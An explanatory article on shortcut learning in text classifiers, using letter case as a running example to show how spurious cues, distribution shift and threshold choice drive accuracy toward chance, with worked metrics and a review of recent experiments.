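# Letter case and other surface cues: when a classifier's accuracy falls to chance

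## Surface cues, distribution shift and chance accuracy

"the trains are running late again" and "THE TRAINS ARE RUNNING LATE AGAIN" are the same complaint to a reader, but they can be different inputs to a text classifier, a program that sorts writing into classes such as complaint and praise. Most current text classifiers build on language models, which do not take in letters directly. A tokenizer first cuts the text into units (tokens) and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. Capitals and small letters often produce different cuts. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, compared the tokenizers of several model families and found that Llama-3's tokenizer keeps "running" whole but splits "RUNNING" into RUN and NING. With Qwen2.5, text in full capitals produced 7.74% more tokens than the same text in its normal case. Some other tokenizers convert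 everything to small letters first, so a model that uses one receives the same input for both complaints.

Letter case is a surface cue, a property of the input's form that can change without changing the content relevant to the label. Other examples are line breaks in a document and the background colour of a picture. A model can detect such a cue and still lose little accuracy when it changes. When Dillitzer and colleagues put whole prompts into capitals, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B, a general-purpose language model, on a set of multiple-choice questions fell from 52.70% to 51.70%.

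Accuracy can fall much further when the cue predicts the answer in the training data. Suppose every complaint in that data, and almost no praise, is in capitals. A classifier can then score almost perfectly by checking for capitals, but it will do no better than chance once complaints and praise both appear in either form. Similar failures occur in sentiment analysis, name recognition, the detection of machine-written text and image recognition, although accuracy falls to chance in some cases and stays well above it in others.

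### What a test score leaves open

Training starts with a collection of labeled examples. The training procedure runs the classifier on them, measures how far its answers are from the labels, and adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to reduce the average error. The procedure doesn't specify how the classifier should arrive at a label. To check that the classifier has learned more than the particular examples it was trained on, developers set aside a random part of the collection before training, called the test set, and score the classifier on it afterwards. Because the split is random, both parts come from the same distribution. Statisticians call such a test set i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed".

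Suppose half of 1,000 customer messages are complaints in capitals, the other half are praise in lowercase, and a random 200 are held back for testing. The rule "capitals mean complaint" labels all 200 correctly, and so does a rule based on what the message says. Only a message on which the rules disagree, such as praise in capitals, could show which one a classifier uses, and the collection contains none. Collecting another million messages from the same source would not help. If the source did contain a few such messages, the test set would too, but they would have little effect on the overall score.

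In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network on a toy problem, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always sat in the top right or bottom left corner, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers removed the link between position and shape. At least three rules would have passed the original test: going by shape, going by position, and counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. The network had learned to use position. The researchers point out that a convolutional network (which applies the same small filters all over the picture) could not have used that rule, so the result depended on the network's design as well as the data.

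### Shortcuts and distribution shift

The common term for such failures comes from that paper, in which Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions, such as real-world use. They brought together failures that researchers had described under separate names, including classifiers that recognised cows by the grass around them and others that recognised pneumonia by the marks of a particular hospital. The intended feature is the property that people want the classifier to judge, here the shape of the object. No amount of training data can determine which property people want.

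Many later writers use "shortcut" to mean the cue rather than the rule built on it. In that sense, a shortcut is a cue that a classifier relies on because it predicts the label in the training data, but it may not predict the label in other data.

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it is later used on, or p_train ≠ p_test in the notation of *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey. Writers usually sort shifts by what changes. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input does not. In a label shift, the classes become more or less common. In a concept shift, the relation between input and label changes. If praise in capitals starts to arrive, that is a covariate shift, because such messages were missing from the training data but their correct label is still praise. For a classifier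 that relies on capitals alone, it amounts to a concept shift, because capitals used to indicate a complaint and no longer distinguish complaints from praise.

There have been several attempts to put the distinction between the two kinds of feature into mathematics. A recent one comes from Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, a paper about choosing optimisation algorithms whose definition applies more widely. They split the input z into two parts, z_core and z_spurious, and write y for the value to predict. The second part is spurious if two conditions hold:

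- in the training data, y still depends on z_spurious once z_core is known;
- in deployment, y is independent of z_spurious once z_core is known.

Suppose some customer messages are so sarcastic that their words alone leave complaint and praise equally likely. If capital letters distinguish the two in the training data but not in later data, a classifier that relies on capitals makes errors on the later messages.

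Taken literally, the definition does not count position as spurious in the stars-and-moons pictures, even though the network relied on it completely. Shape alone determines the label in those pictures, so position adds no information once the shape is known, and the first condition fails. One solution is to define the core feature as what a classifier can extract from the input, which is nearly always imperfect.

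In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) note that the field still has no unified formal definition of shortcut learning, and they instead measure the classifier's behaviour on pairs of inputs. A classifier that follows case alone gives different answers to two messages that mean the same but differ in case, which scores −1. It gives the same answer to two messages in the same case with opposite meanings, which scores +1. The shortcut bias is half the difference between the average scores for the two kinds of pair, here (1 − (−1))/2 = 1, the maximum. A classifier that goes by meaning scores 0 on both kinds and has a bias of 0. The measure works even when the cue always matches the label in training, but someone has to supply pairs in which it doesn't.

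### Accuracy, macro-F1 and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of examples that a classifier gets right. Suppose a test set has 50 complaints and 50 messages of praise, and a classifier correctly labels 40 of the complaints and 30 of the messages of praise. Its accuracy is 70/100, or 0.70.

Chance accuracy is the accuracy of guessing without looking at the input. A guesser that answers "complaint" with probability q is right, on average, on a share q of the complaints and 1 − q of the praise. If the two classes are equally common, its expected accuracy is ½ whatever q is. With 90 messages of praise and 10 complaints, always answering "praise" scores 0.90, so accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how common the classes are. On 100 examples, the score from tossing a fair coin has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so a result of 0.55 is no evidence of skill when chance is ½. On 10,000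 examples, the standard deviation is half a percentage point.

A score far below 0.50 differs from chance. Tanaka and colleagues describe a classifier that gets every training point right and every test point wrong because the link between cue and class is reversed in the test data. The classifier still follows the cue perfectly, so swapping its test answers would make them all correct.

Macro-F1 is calculated from the precision and recall of each class, which Opitz (2024) defines in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*. For complaints, precision is the share of the classifier's "complaint" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of actual complaints that it finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes. The classifier above answered "complaint" 60 times and was right 40 times, so for complaints its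 precision is 0.667, its recall 0.80 and its F1 0.727. For praise, precision is 30/40 and recall is 30/50, which gives an F1 of 0.667. The macro-F1 is 0.697, close to the accuracy.

Accuracy and macro-F1 differ when a classifier always gives the same answer. If it labels all 100 messages complaints, half of its answers are correct, so precision for complaints is 0.5. It has found every complaint, so recall is 1, and the F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1/1.5 = 0.667. For praise, precision would be 0/0, but Opitz gives an equivalent F1 formula that avoids this. It divides twice the number of correct answers for a class by the sum of the number of times the classifier named the class and the number of times the class occurs. For praise, that is 0/(0 + 50) = 0. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, 0.333. Guessing by coin toss also gives an accuracy of 0.50, but precision and recall are about 0.5 for both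 classes, so macro-F1 is about 0.5 too. On balanced classes, a macro-F1 of 0.333 with an accuracy of 0.50 therefore indicates that the classifier names one class every time.

Many classifiers first produce a score and then compare it with a threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. *LxCIM* (2025) describes it as the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. If three complaints score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three messages of praise score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the complaint scores higher in eight of the nine pairs of one complaint and one message of praise, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.889. A tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair. In an example from *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), 20 of 36 pairs are in the right order and 3 are tied, which gives (20 + 1.5)/36 = 0.597.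 An AUROC of 0.5 means that the scores rank positive examples above negative ones no better than chance.

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier in the small example gets four of six messages right. Suppose that something about new messages raises all six scores by the same amount, enough for all of them to pass the threshold. Accuracy drops to 0.50, but the AUROC stays at 0.889 because the ranking of the messages hasn't changed. A higher threshold would restore the accuracy, though *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) points out that the AUROC does not indicate which threshold to use.

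On two equally common classes, the measures come apart like this:

| Behaviour of the classifier | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives random scores and answers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gives every input the same score and the same answer | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.50 |
| Ranks all inputs correctly, but all scores pass the threshold | 0.50 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| Ranks and labels every input the wrong way round | 0 | 0 | 0 |

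### From a cue in the data to a failure

A surface cue can lower a classifier's accuracy on new data only if the cue is correlated with the label in the training data, the classifier relies on it, and the correlation no longer holds in the new data. Each condition needs its own evidence, and published results often establish only one or two.

Counting can show whether the data contains a cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, separates cues that exist in the world from cues that the collection process creates. If annoyed customers type in capitals more often, the link will appear in any representative sample. If the complaints came from an old system that stored everything in capitals, the collection process created the link, and it may disappear in the next batch.

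A classifier does not necessarily use every cue in the data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and selected ten surface patterns that were each associated with a particular label. They then had a language model edit each pattern out of examples while preserving the relation between the sentences, and measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated label dropped. A classifier built on the language model BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, and one built on its successor RoBERTa relied on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though that pattern multiplied the odds of its label by about ten. The researchers acknowledge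 that the method is limited because an edit cannot remove a pattern while holding everything else in the sentence fixed.

New data can also leave a cue intact, and then even a classifier that depends on it heavily will look robust. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, ranked question-answering models trained on the SQuAD dataset by how little they relied on five known shortcuts, and compared that ranking with the models' scores on several datasets. Scores on SQuAD's own held-out questions matched the ranking fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Scores on SearchQA and NaturalQuestions, two datasets from other sources that researchers use to test generalisation, matched it much less well, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.09. This is partly because the datasets share shortcuts. A model trained on SearchQA lost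 about five times as much accuracy as one trained on SQuAD when the shortcuts stopped working.

The cleanest test controls the cue directly. In an experiment from *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), an ordinarily trained text classifier scored 0.870 on examples where a planted cue agreed with the label, 0.759 where the cue was absent and 0.574 where it pointed to the wrong label. The average of these scores is 0.734, which looks like a modest weakness and hides a gap of almost 30 points between the highest and lowest. The classifier stayed above 0.50 even when the cue was misleading, so it must have been using something besides the cue. How far accuracy falls depends on how closely the classifier follows the cue and how often the cue still agrees with the label. For a classifier that follows only the cue, a one-line formula gives the size of the drop.

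## How accuracy falls when a classifier follows one cue

The formula comes from a model small enough to solve by hand. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) reduces classification to a label and two features, each with two possible values. (OOD stands for "out of distribution" and refers to data that differs from the training data.) The model gives both the size of the drop in accuracy and the point at which ordinary training starts to favor the cue.

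### Two features and one score

In the earlier example of customer messages, the label Y is +1 for a complaint and −1 for praise, and the two are equally common. The intended feature Z is +1 if the words of a message suggest a complaint and −1 if they suggest praise. The cue S is the letter case, +1 for capitals and −1 for lowercase.

Z matches Y with probability (1 + γ)/2, where γ measures how reliable the words are. At γ = 1 they always indicate the correct label, and at γ = 0 they do no better than chance. The cue-label correlation, ρ, is the share of messages in which case matches the label minus the share in which it doesn't. The two shares add up to 1, so S matches Y with probability (1 + ρ)/2. Li keeps γ the same in all data but lets ρ differ between the training data (ρ_train) and the new data (ρ_test).

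The classifier is linear. It calculates the score w_Z·Z + w_S·S and answers "complaint" if the score is above zero and "praise" if it is below. When the two features agree, any positive weights lead to the answer they share. When they disagree, the larger weight decides. A classifier with w_Z = 0.5 and w_S = 0.6 therefore gives exactly the same answers as one that ignores the words completely. Both are wrong whenever case doesn't match the label, so

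error = (1 − ρ_test)/2, and accuracy = (1 + ρ_test)/2.

On the training data, the same classifier has an error of (1 − ρ_train)/2, so its accuracy drops by (ρ_train − ρ_test)/2 on the test data. If the correlation falls from 0.8 to 0, accuracy falls from 90% to 50%.

Many real classifiers follow a cue only some of the time. If a classifier is right on a share a of the inputs where the cue matches the label, and on a share b of those where it doesn't, its accuracy is a(1 + ρ_test)/2 + b(1 − ρ_test)/2. A classifier that always follows the cue has a = 1 and b = 0. For the text classifier with the planted cue, a was 0.870 and b was 0.574, so it would score 0.722 on data where the cue matched the label half of the time. As long as a and b stay the same, no change in the correlation between cue and label can bring its accuracy below 0.574.

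### When training switches to the cue

Li fits the weights by logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear classifier. The margin is the score multiplied by Y. It is positive when the answer is right, and in that case it grows as the score moves further from zero. The loss on each example is log(1 + e^(−margin)), which falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero. A ridge penalty, λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, stops the weights from growing forever.

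Suppose first that the words are perfectly reliable (γ = 1). A classifier could ignore case and make no errors, yet training still gives case some weight because the loss depends on the size of the margin as well as its sign. The margin is w_Z + w_S where case matches the label and w_Z − w_S where it doesn't. If case matches in 90% of the messages, a little weight on case raises the margin on those and lowers it on the other 10%, which reduces the average loss.

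Li proves that this process causes no errors. For any ρ_train between 0 and 1 and any positive penalty, the trained weights satisfy 0 < w_S < w_Z, so the classifier always follows the words, even if the relation between case and label later changes. The proof writes the training objective as the sum of a function of w_Z + w_S and a function of w_Z − w_S, and shows that each has its minimum at a positive value. With ρ_train = 0.8 and λ = 0.1, for example, the weights are w_Z ≈ 1.36 and w_S ≈ 0.69. The margin is 2.05 when case matches the label and 0.67 when it doesn't, so praise in capitals gets a score closer to zero but is still classified correctly.

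The result changes when the words are sometimes wrong (γ < 1). The trained classifier then gives the answer that case suggests on every input if ρ_train is greater than γ, and the answer that the words suggest if ρ_train is smaller than γ. This threshold does not depend on the strength of the penalty.

Only the messages on which the two features disagree affect this outcome. With γ = 0.55 and ρ_train = 0.80, the values Li uses in a simulation, the words are right 77.5% of the time and case is right 90% of the time. Case is right and the words are wrong in 20.25% of the messages, while the reverse is true in only 7.75%. Going by case is therefore the better policy on this data, and on a random test set it would score 90%, against 77.5% for going by the words. Similarly, in a standard image test with coloured digits, colour predicts the label better than shape does. Even a small advantage is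 enough. If case is right 99% of the time and the words 98%, the trained classifier still follows case whenever the two disagree.

More data from the same source makes the switch more certain. Li considers a simplified learner that picks either "go by the words" or "go by case", whichever makes fewer errors on n training examples. It picks case with probability at least 1 − exp(−n(ρ_train − γ)²/8). For the values above, this lower bound is 14% with 20 examples, 54% with 100 and 99.1% with 600.

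### Worse than the words, at chance and below it

A classifier that has switched to the cue does not necessarily fail. Going by the words gives an accuracy of (1 + γ)/2, so the cue-follower does worse than that only if ρ_test is below γ, and the gap is (γ − ρ_test)/2. Its accuracy is exactly at chance when ρ_test is 0, and below chance when ρ_test is negative. With γ = 0.55, the same trained classifier can end up anywhere in this table:

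| ρ_test | Accuracy going by case | Accuracy going by the words | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 90% | 77.5% | Same as in training |
| 0.70 | 85% | 77.5% | Case is weaker but still the better guide |
| 0.55 | 77.5% | 77.5% | No difference |
| 0.20 | 60% | 77.5% | Worse than the words, better than chance |
| 0 | 50% | 77.5% | Chance |
| −0.30 | 35% | 77.5% | Below chance |
| −1 | 0% | 77.5% | Every answer wrong |

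Li checked two of these rows by simulation. The training data always had γ = 0.55 and ρ_train = 0.80, and Li ran 1,400 repetitions at each of 15 sample sizes between 20 and 600. On new data with ρ_test = −0.30, the average error moved towards the 65% that the formula predicts, which is worse than chance. With ρ_test = 0.70, it stayed below the 22.5% error of classifying by the words. The classifier was the same in both tests, so nobody could have predicted from its weights alone whether it would fail.

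Many ordinary changes set ρ_test to 0, which puts accuracy at chance. If every message arrives in the same case, that case matches the label in half of a balanced set. The same is true if case varies independently of the label. Accuracy in this model can fall as far as zero, but to push it well below chance, something has to link the cue to the wrong label, which is less likely to happen by accident.

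### How small the change can be

Suppose a classifier uses letter case alone, labeling messages in capitals as complaints and messages in lowercase as praise. In a set of 500 complaints and 500 messages of praise, 495 of the complaints are in capitals and 495 of the messages of praise are in lowercase. The classifier labels 990 of the 1,000 messages (99%) correctly, and the correlation between case and the true label is 0.98.

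Suppose we convert a random 10% of the messages to lowercase. Nearly all the praise is already in lowercase, so the edit mostly affects complaints. On average, 49.5 of the 495 complaints in capitals become errors, and 0.5 of the 5 praise messages in capitals become correct. That leaves 990 − 49.5 + 0.5 = 941 correct answers, an accuracy of 94.1%. If we convert every message, the classifier labels all 1,000 as praise and gets 500 right.

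| Edit | Expected correct answers | ρ_test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 990 | 0.98 |
| Lowercase a random 100 messages | 941 | 0.882 |
| Lowercase a random 500 | 745 | 0.49 |
| Lowercase all 1,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Swap capitals and lowercase in a random 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Swap capitals and lowercase in all 1,000 | 10 | −0.98 |

When people report that a small change ruined a classifier, "small" may describe the edit to each message or the number of messages edited. Lowercasing a message is a trivial edit to a reader, because every word stays in place, but it removes everything that this classifier uses. Accuracy falls linearly, by 4.9 percentage points for each additional 10% of messages in lowercase, so lowercasing a few random messages has little effect. The effect is larger if someone chooses the messages deliberately, and lowercasing 100 capitalised complaints, rather than 100 random messages,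 would bring accuracy down to 89%.

Accuracy is most likely to collapse suddenly when one decision affects every input at once. For example, a programmer can add a single line of code that lowercases all messages before they reach the classifier, raising the share of affected messages from 0% to 100%. Researchers have measured such a collapse in a sentiment classifier trained on text in upper and lower case.

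### A misplaced threshold and lost information

Accuracy can fall to 50% while the ranking of the inputs stays intact, as in the earlier example where every score passed the threshold. When a cue fails, whether the ranking stays intact depends on how much weight the classifier gives the intended feature.

Consider a classifier with the score 4S + Z, where S is the cue from case and Z the cue from the words. Training can easily produce such weights. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) solved a similar model without a penalty and found that each feature with values +1 and −1 gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that it matches the label. If case matches the label 98% of the time and the words 72.5%, the weights are 3.89 and 0.97, or about four to one. The possible values of 4S + Z on the training data are 5, 3, −3 and −5. Z is too small to change the sign, so the answer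 always follows case.

Suppose all new messages are in capitals, so S is always +1, and the words point to the correct label in each message. Complaints score 5 and praise scores 3. Both scores are above zero, so the classifier labels everything a complaint, and its accuracy is 50%. But every complaint still scores higher than every message of praise, so the AUROC is 1, and raising the threshold from 0 to 4 makes every label correct.

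A classifier with the score 4S, which gives the words no weight, also has an accuracy of 50% on these messages. But it gives every message a score of 4, so its AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can raise its accuracy. Improving it would require retraining it or giving it different inputs.

In an intermediate case, the new messages are in capitals or lowercase at random, while the words still always indicate the right class. The accuracy of 4S + Z is again 50%. Complaints score 5 or −3 and praise scores 3 or −5, so a complaint in lowercase ranks below praise in capitals. The AUROC is 0.75, and the best single threshold gives an accuracy of 75%. Classifying every message correctly takes two thresholds, 4 for messages in capitals and −4 for messages in lowercase. A cue that stays at one value is easier to correct for than one that varies at random, though accuracy before correction is 50% in both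 cases.

A user cannot find the new threshold from the training data. Any value between −3 and 3 gives the same answers on that data, and none of those values works on messages that are all in capitals. *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (2023) makes the general point that a model can have a consistently good AUROC on two datasets while the best threshold differs greatly between them. The user needs some labeled new messages, or at least needs to know that about half of the new messages are complaints, in which case a threshold midway through the ranking works.

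Choosing the threshold with the test labels shows how accurate the classifier could be, but a user without labels would not reach that accuracy. In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026) instead chose thresholds for their detectors of machine-written text on held-out data from the training distribution, and kept them fixed for the new data. This method is closer to real use, but it would leave the accuracy of 4S + Z at 50% in the example.

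*MAGE* (2023) reports two tests in which a detector of machine-written text had similar average recall, but adjusting its threshold helped in only one. The detector was built on the language model Longformer, and the average was taken over its recall on human and machine text, which equals accuracy when the classes are balanced. On kinds of text missing from its training data, the detector averaged 68.40%, recognising 98.75% of the machine text but only 38.05% of the human text. The AUROC was 0.93, so the detector's scores still separated most human text from machine text, and a threshold adjusted with 0.1% of the data from the missing kinds of text raised the average to 81.78%. In the other test, GPT-3.5 had reworded some of the texts, and reworded human writing counted as machine-written. The average was almost the same, 66.94%, but the AUROC was only 0.75, and the adjusted threshold lowered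 the average to 62.92%.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, found an even larger effect in models that check whether a described case complies with a written rule. One of them, Qwen3Guard, had an AUROC of 0.908, but its F1 was 0.158 at its built-in threshold and 0.804 at a threshold set with ten labeled pairs. The same experiments show that a high AUROC is not evidence that a classifier uses the intended feature. The detectors' accuracy did not change when the researchers deleted or replaced the rule, because the scores separated the two classes using only the description of the case.

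### Where the model stops applying

Li's model assumes two features with two values each, independent errors and a linear score. Relaxing these assumptions mostly worsens the results, especially the reassuring one about perfectly reliable words. Li presents the simulations as checks of the theorems rather than as evidence about real datasets.

Several cues can together outweigh the intended feature even when none of them does so alone. In Alavi's version, the weights of independent cues add up. Suppose the words are right 95% of the time, and case and line breaks are each right 85% of the time. The words have a weight of 2.944 and each cue has a weight of 1.735, so neither cue alone outweighs the words. The two cues together have a weight of 3.469, so the classifier mislabels a message when both are misleading, even if the words are right.

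Removing a helpful cue can also let a misleading one decide the answer. Suppose the words have a weight of 2.197 (right 90% of the time), case has 2.944 (95%) and line breaks have 1.386 (80%). If only case is misleading, the margin is 2.197 + 1.386 − 2.944 = 0.639, and the classifier answers correctly. If it is retrained without line breaks, the margin is 2.197 − 2.944 = −0.747, and it answers incorrectly. In simulations covering 19,200 combinations of removed cues and groups of inputs, Alavi found that this additive rule predicted the direction of the change in accuracy 99.4% of the time.

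The size of the features matters too. In Li's model, both features are +1 or −1, and the training objective is an average over the whole distribution. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input always equalled the label. A second input, the cue, matched the label 90% of the time but was ten times as large. The other 298 were random noise. The classifier reached 100% accuracy on the training data but less than 40% on new data where the cue matched the label only 10% of the time.

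Because the cue was so large, a small weight on it produced large margins. The classifier fitted the remaining 100 or so training examples, in which the cue was wrong, by using their random noise, which did not help with new examples. The same happened with a ridge penalty. Puli and colleagues then changed the loss so that it rises again once a margin passes a certain size, which encourages equal margins on all examples. They proved that a linear classifier with equal margins in this task gives weight only to the input that equals the label.

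Neural networks are not linear, and they can come to rely on a cue because it is simpler. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a two-layer network whose label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is useful alone. A third input is a cue that almost always matches the label. The labels contain no noise, so the two-input pattern is perfectly reliable, and the network is trained on enough examples to learn it if the cue were absent. Even so, the network learns the cue first, and the cue then suppresses learning of the pattern. As the number of inputs grows and exceptions to the cue become rarer, accuracy approaches 100% where the cue matches the label and 0% where it doesn't, as it would for a classifier that followed only the cue. Preliminary results suggest that if the share of exceptions stays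 constant, the network eventually learns the pattern without forgetting the cue.

The assumption that the words and case err independently matters most for whether a new threshold can restore the lost accuracy. If they tend to be wrong in the same messages, the words add less information beyond case, and training gives them less weight. The classifier then ranks messages less well once case stops being useful. The model also assumes that changing S leaves Z intact. This is only approximately true of real text, because changing the case often changes the tokens too, which can make the words harder for the classifier to use.

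## A sentiment classifier trained on upper and lower case

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, planted letter case as a cue in film reviews and measured how much accuracy remained without it. The reviews came from SST-2, a standard collection of sentences labeled positive or negative. For a chosen share of the training examples, the shortcut ratio, Singh put negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lowercase. The rest stayed as they were. Singh then fine-tuned two small language models on these examples, Llama 3.2 1B from Meta and Gemma 3 1B from Google. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a particular task.)

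Singh repeated this at several ratios and scored each classifier with and without the cue. When the training data contained no planted cue, Llama labeled 93.2% of the clean test sentences correctly and Gemma 91.8%. At a ratio of 99%, Llama's score on clean sentences was 49.0% and Gemma's was 60.2%. Random guessing on the 500 test sentences would score between about 45.6% and 54.4% in 19 out of 20 attempts. Llama's score is within that range, and Gemma's is well above it.

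### What lowercase indicates

Even the clean test sentences carry a cue. Powalski and Stanisławek (2020) point out in *UniCase* that SST is the only task with lowercased text in GLUE, a widely used group of language tests. The clean sentences are therefore in lowercase, like every positive sentence in Singh's training data.

Each classifier in this series learned from 2,000 examples. If half of them were positive, then at a ratio of 99%, about 990 of the 1,000 negative sentences were in capitals. The other 10 were in lowercase, as were all 1,000 positive ones, so the odds that a lowercase training sentence was positive were 100 to 1. At a ratio of 95% the odds were 20 to 1, and at 90% they were 10 to 1. In general they are 1/(1 − r) to 1, where r is the ratio.

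A classifier that combines the evidence correctly multiplies these odds by the evidence from the wording. At a ratio of 99%, it calls a lowercase sentence negative only if the wording favors "negative" by more than 100 to 1. It will therefore mislabel a lukewarm review as positive, though it may still label a furious one correctly. It labels lowercase positive sentences correctly because case and wording both favor "positive".

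This also explains why the last few percentage points of the ratio matter so much. Raising the ratio from 0% to 90% multiplies the odds by ten, and raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies them by ten again. In Singh's plots, clean accuracy drops rapidly as the ratio rises.

### How much of the fall the odds explain

The odds alone would not have brought Llama down to 49.0%. For a rough calculation, suppose first that the wording of every sentence is equally clear. An accuracy of 93.2% then means that the wording favors one class by 0.932/0.068, or about 13.7 to 1. Once the ratio passes 92.7%, lowercase outweighs the wording, and the classifier calls every clean sentence positive and scores 50%.

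Real sentences vary in clarity, so a gradual decline is more plausible. Suppose instead that the strength of the evidence from the wording follows a bell curve for each class, and that the curves are equally wide and far enough apart to give 93.2% accuracy when the odds are even. Adding the odds from case then gives the last column of this table.

| Shortcut ratio | Lowercase negatives among 2,000 examples | Odds that a lowercase sentence is positive | Clean accuracy if only the odds mattered |
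|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 1 to 1 | 93.2% |
| 90% | 100 | 10 to 1 | 88% |
| 95% | 50 | 20 to 1 | 84% |
| 99% | 10 | 100 to 1 | 74% |

At a ratio of 99%, this ideal classifier would still recognise almost all positive sentences and 48% of the negative ones. Llama did 25 percentage points worse. For Gemma, the same calculation starts from 91.8% and gives 70%, but Gemma scored 60.2%.

The most likely reason for the shortfall is that the training data had very few examples showing how much weight to give wording. At this ratio, case alone gives the right label for 99.5% of the training examples, so a classifier that uses it has almost no errors left to correct. Only ten lowercase negatives show that wording can outweigh case. The ideal classifier in the calculation is given the exact weight of the wording and doesn't have to learn it.

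If the odds alone caused the drop in accuracy, dividing the classifier's odds for "positive" by 100 would restore the original accuracy. But Singh reports accuracy, not AUROC, so we can't tell from the results whether Llama could still rank positive sentences above negative ones.

### Five times as much data

Singh trained the classifiers again to compare repairs, this time on 10,000 examples. At the same 99% ratio and without any repair, Llama scored 69.6% on clean sentences and Gemma scored 61.2%. Both scored above 98% when case matched the label. Gemma's accuracy on clean sentences had hardly changed, but Llama's was 20.6 points higher than before and close to the 74% expected from the odds alone.

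The larger training set has the same share of lowercase negatives but contains about 50 of them instead of 10, which may have been enough for Llama to learn how much weight to give the wording. Experiments on pairs of cues have tested whether the number or the share matters more. The two sets of runs also used different test sentences, 500 in one and 2,000 in the other. SST-2's usual development set has only 872 sentences, according to PyTorch's *Source code for torchtext.datasets.sst2*, so more than half of the 2,000 must have come from elsewhere, most likely from the large training file.

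Luck in training is another possible cause. Each run depends on a seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples, and the main results come from a single seed. Singh also plots curves for three other seeds. The captions describe these as additional runs, but in the plots they are labelled "illustrative seed variants", and only the original curve is labelled "observed". It is unclear whether the extra curves are measurements, so they can't show how much of Llama's 20-point difference is due to chance. The evidence for the fall to 50% comes from one model at one training size.

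### A cue with a smaller effect

Singh also planted a speaker prefix, a tag at the start of the sentence that matched the label. At a ratio of 99% and with 10,000 examples, Llama scored 86.0% on sentences without the cue and Gemma scored 88.2%. With the cue, they scored 14.0 and 11.5 points higher. The corresponding gaps for letter case were 30.2 and 37.4 points.

Singh trained probes on the classifiers' internal activations, the numbers that a model computes while it processes a text. The probes identified a sentence's prefix with perfect or near-perfect accuracy. A classifier can thus contain clear information about a cue without depending on it as heavily as these classifiers depended on case.

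Part of the difference may come from what the absence of a cue indicates. A sentence always has some letter case, and in Singh's data lowercase marks the positive class, whereas a missing prefix need not favor either class. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) reports a clearer example of a cue that is usually absent. The names of certain actors appeared only in positive reviews and others only in negative ones, and just 0.3% of the training set contained such a name. The classifier averaged 77% accuracy on the original reviews. Adding a "good" actor to negative reviews reduced accuracy on them from 69.9% to 33.4%, and adding a "bad" actor to positive reviews reduced it from 84.1% to 54.3%. Because few training reviews contained a planted name, its absence was weak evidence about the label, and the classifier had to learn from the wording of the other reviews.

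### The angle between two probes

Singh's explanation for the milder prefix result is geometric. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights form a direction in the space of activations. At every layer of the model, Singh trained one probe to predict sentiment and another to predict the cue. The entanglement measure, CDRE, is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between their directions:

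CDRE = |w_label · w_cue| / (‖w_label‖ ‖w_cue‖).

The similarity between the letter-case direction and the sentiment probe's direction is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they lie on the same line. If the directions are close together, changing the letter case also moves the activations along the sentiment probe's direction. If they are perpendicular, moving the activations any distance along the letter-case direction leaves the sentiment probe's score unchanged.

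In the repair runs, the final value for letter case was 0.2835 in Llama and 0.2253 in Gemma, or angles of about 74 and 77 degrees. For the speaker prefix, the values were 0.0072 and 0.0085, so the directions were almost exactly perpendicular. Singh concludes that a cue is harmful when its direction lines up with the label's direction, and that developers can use the measure to decide whether a repair is worthwhile.

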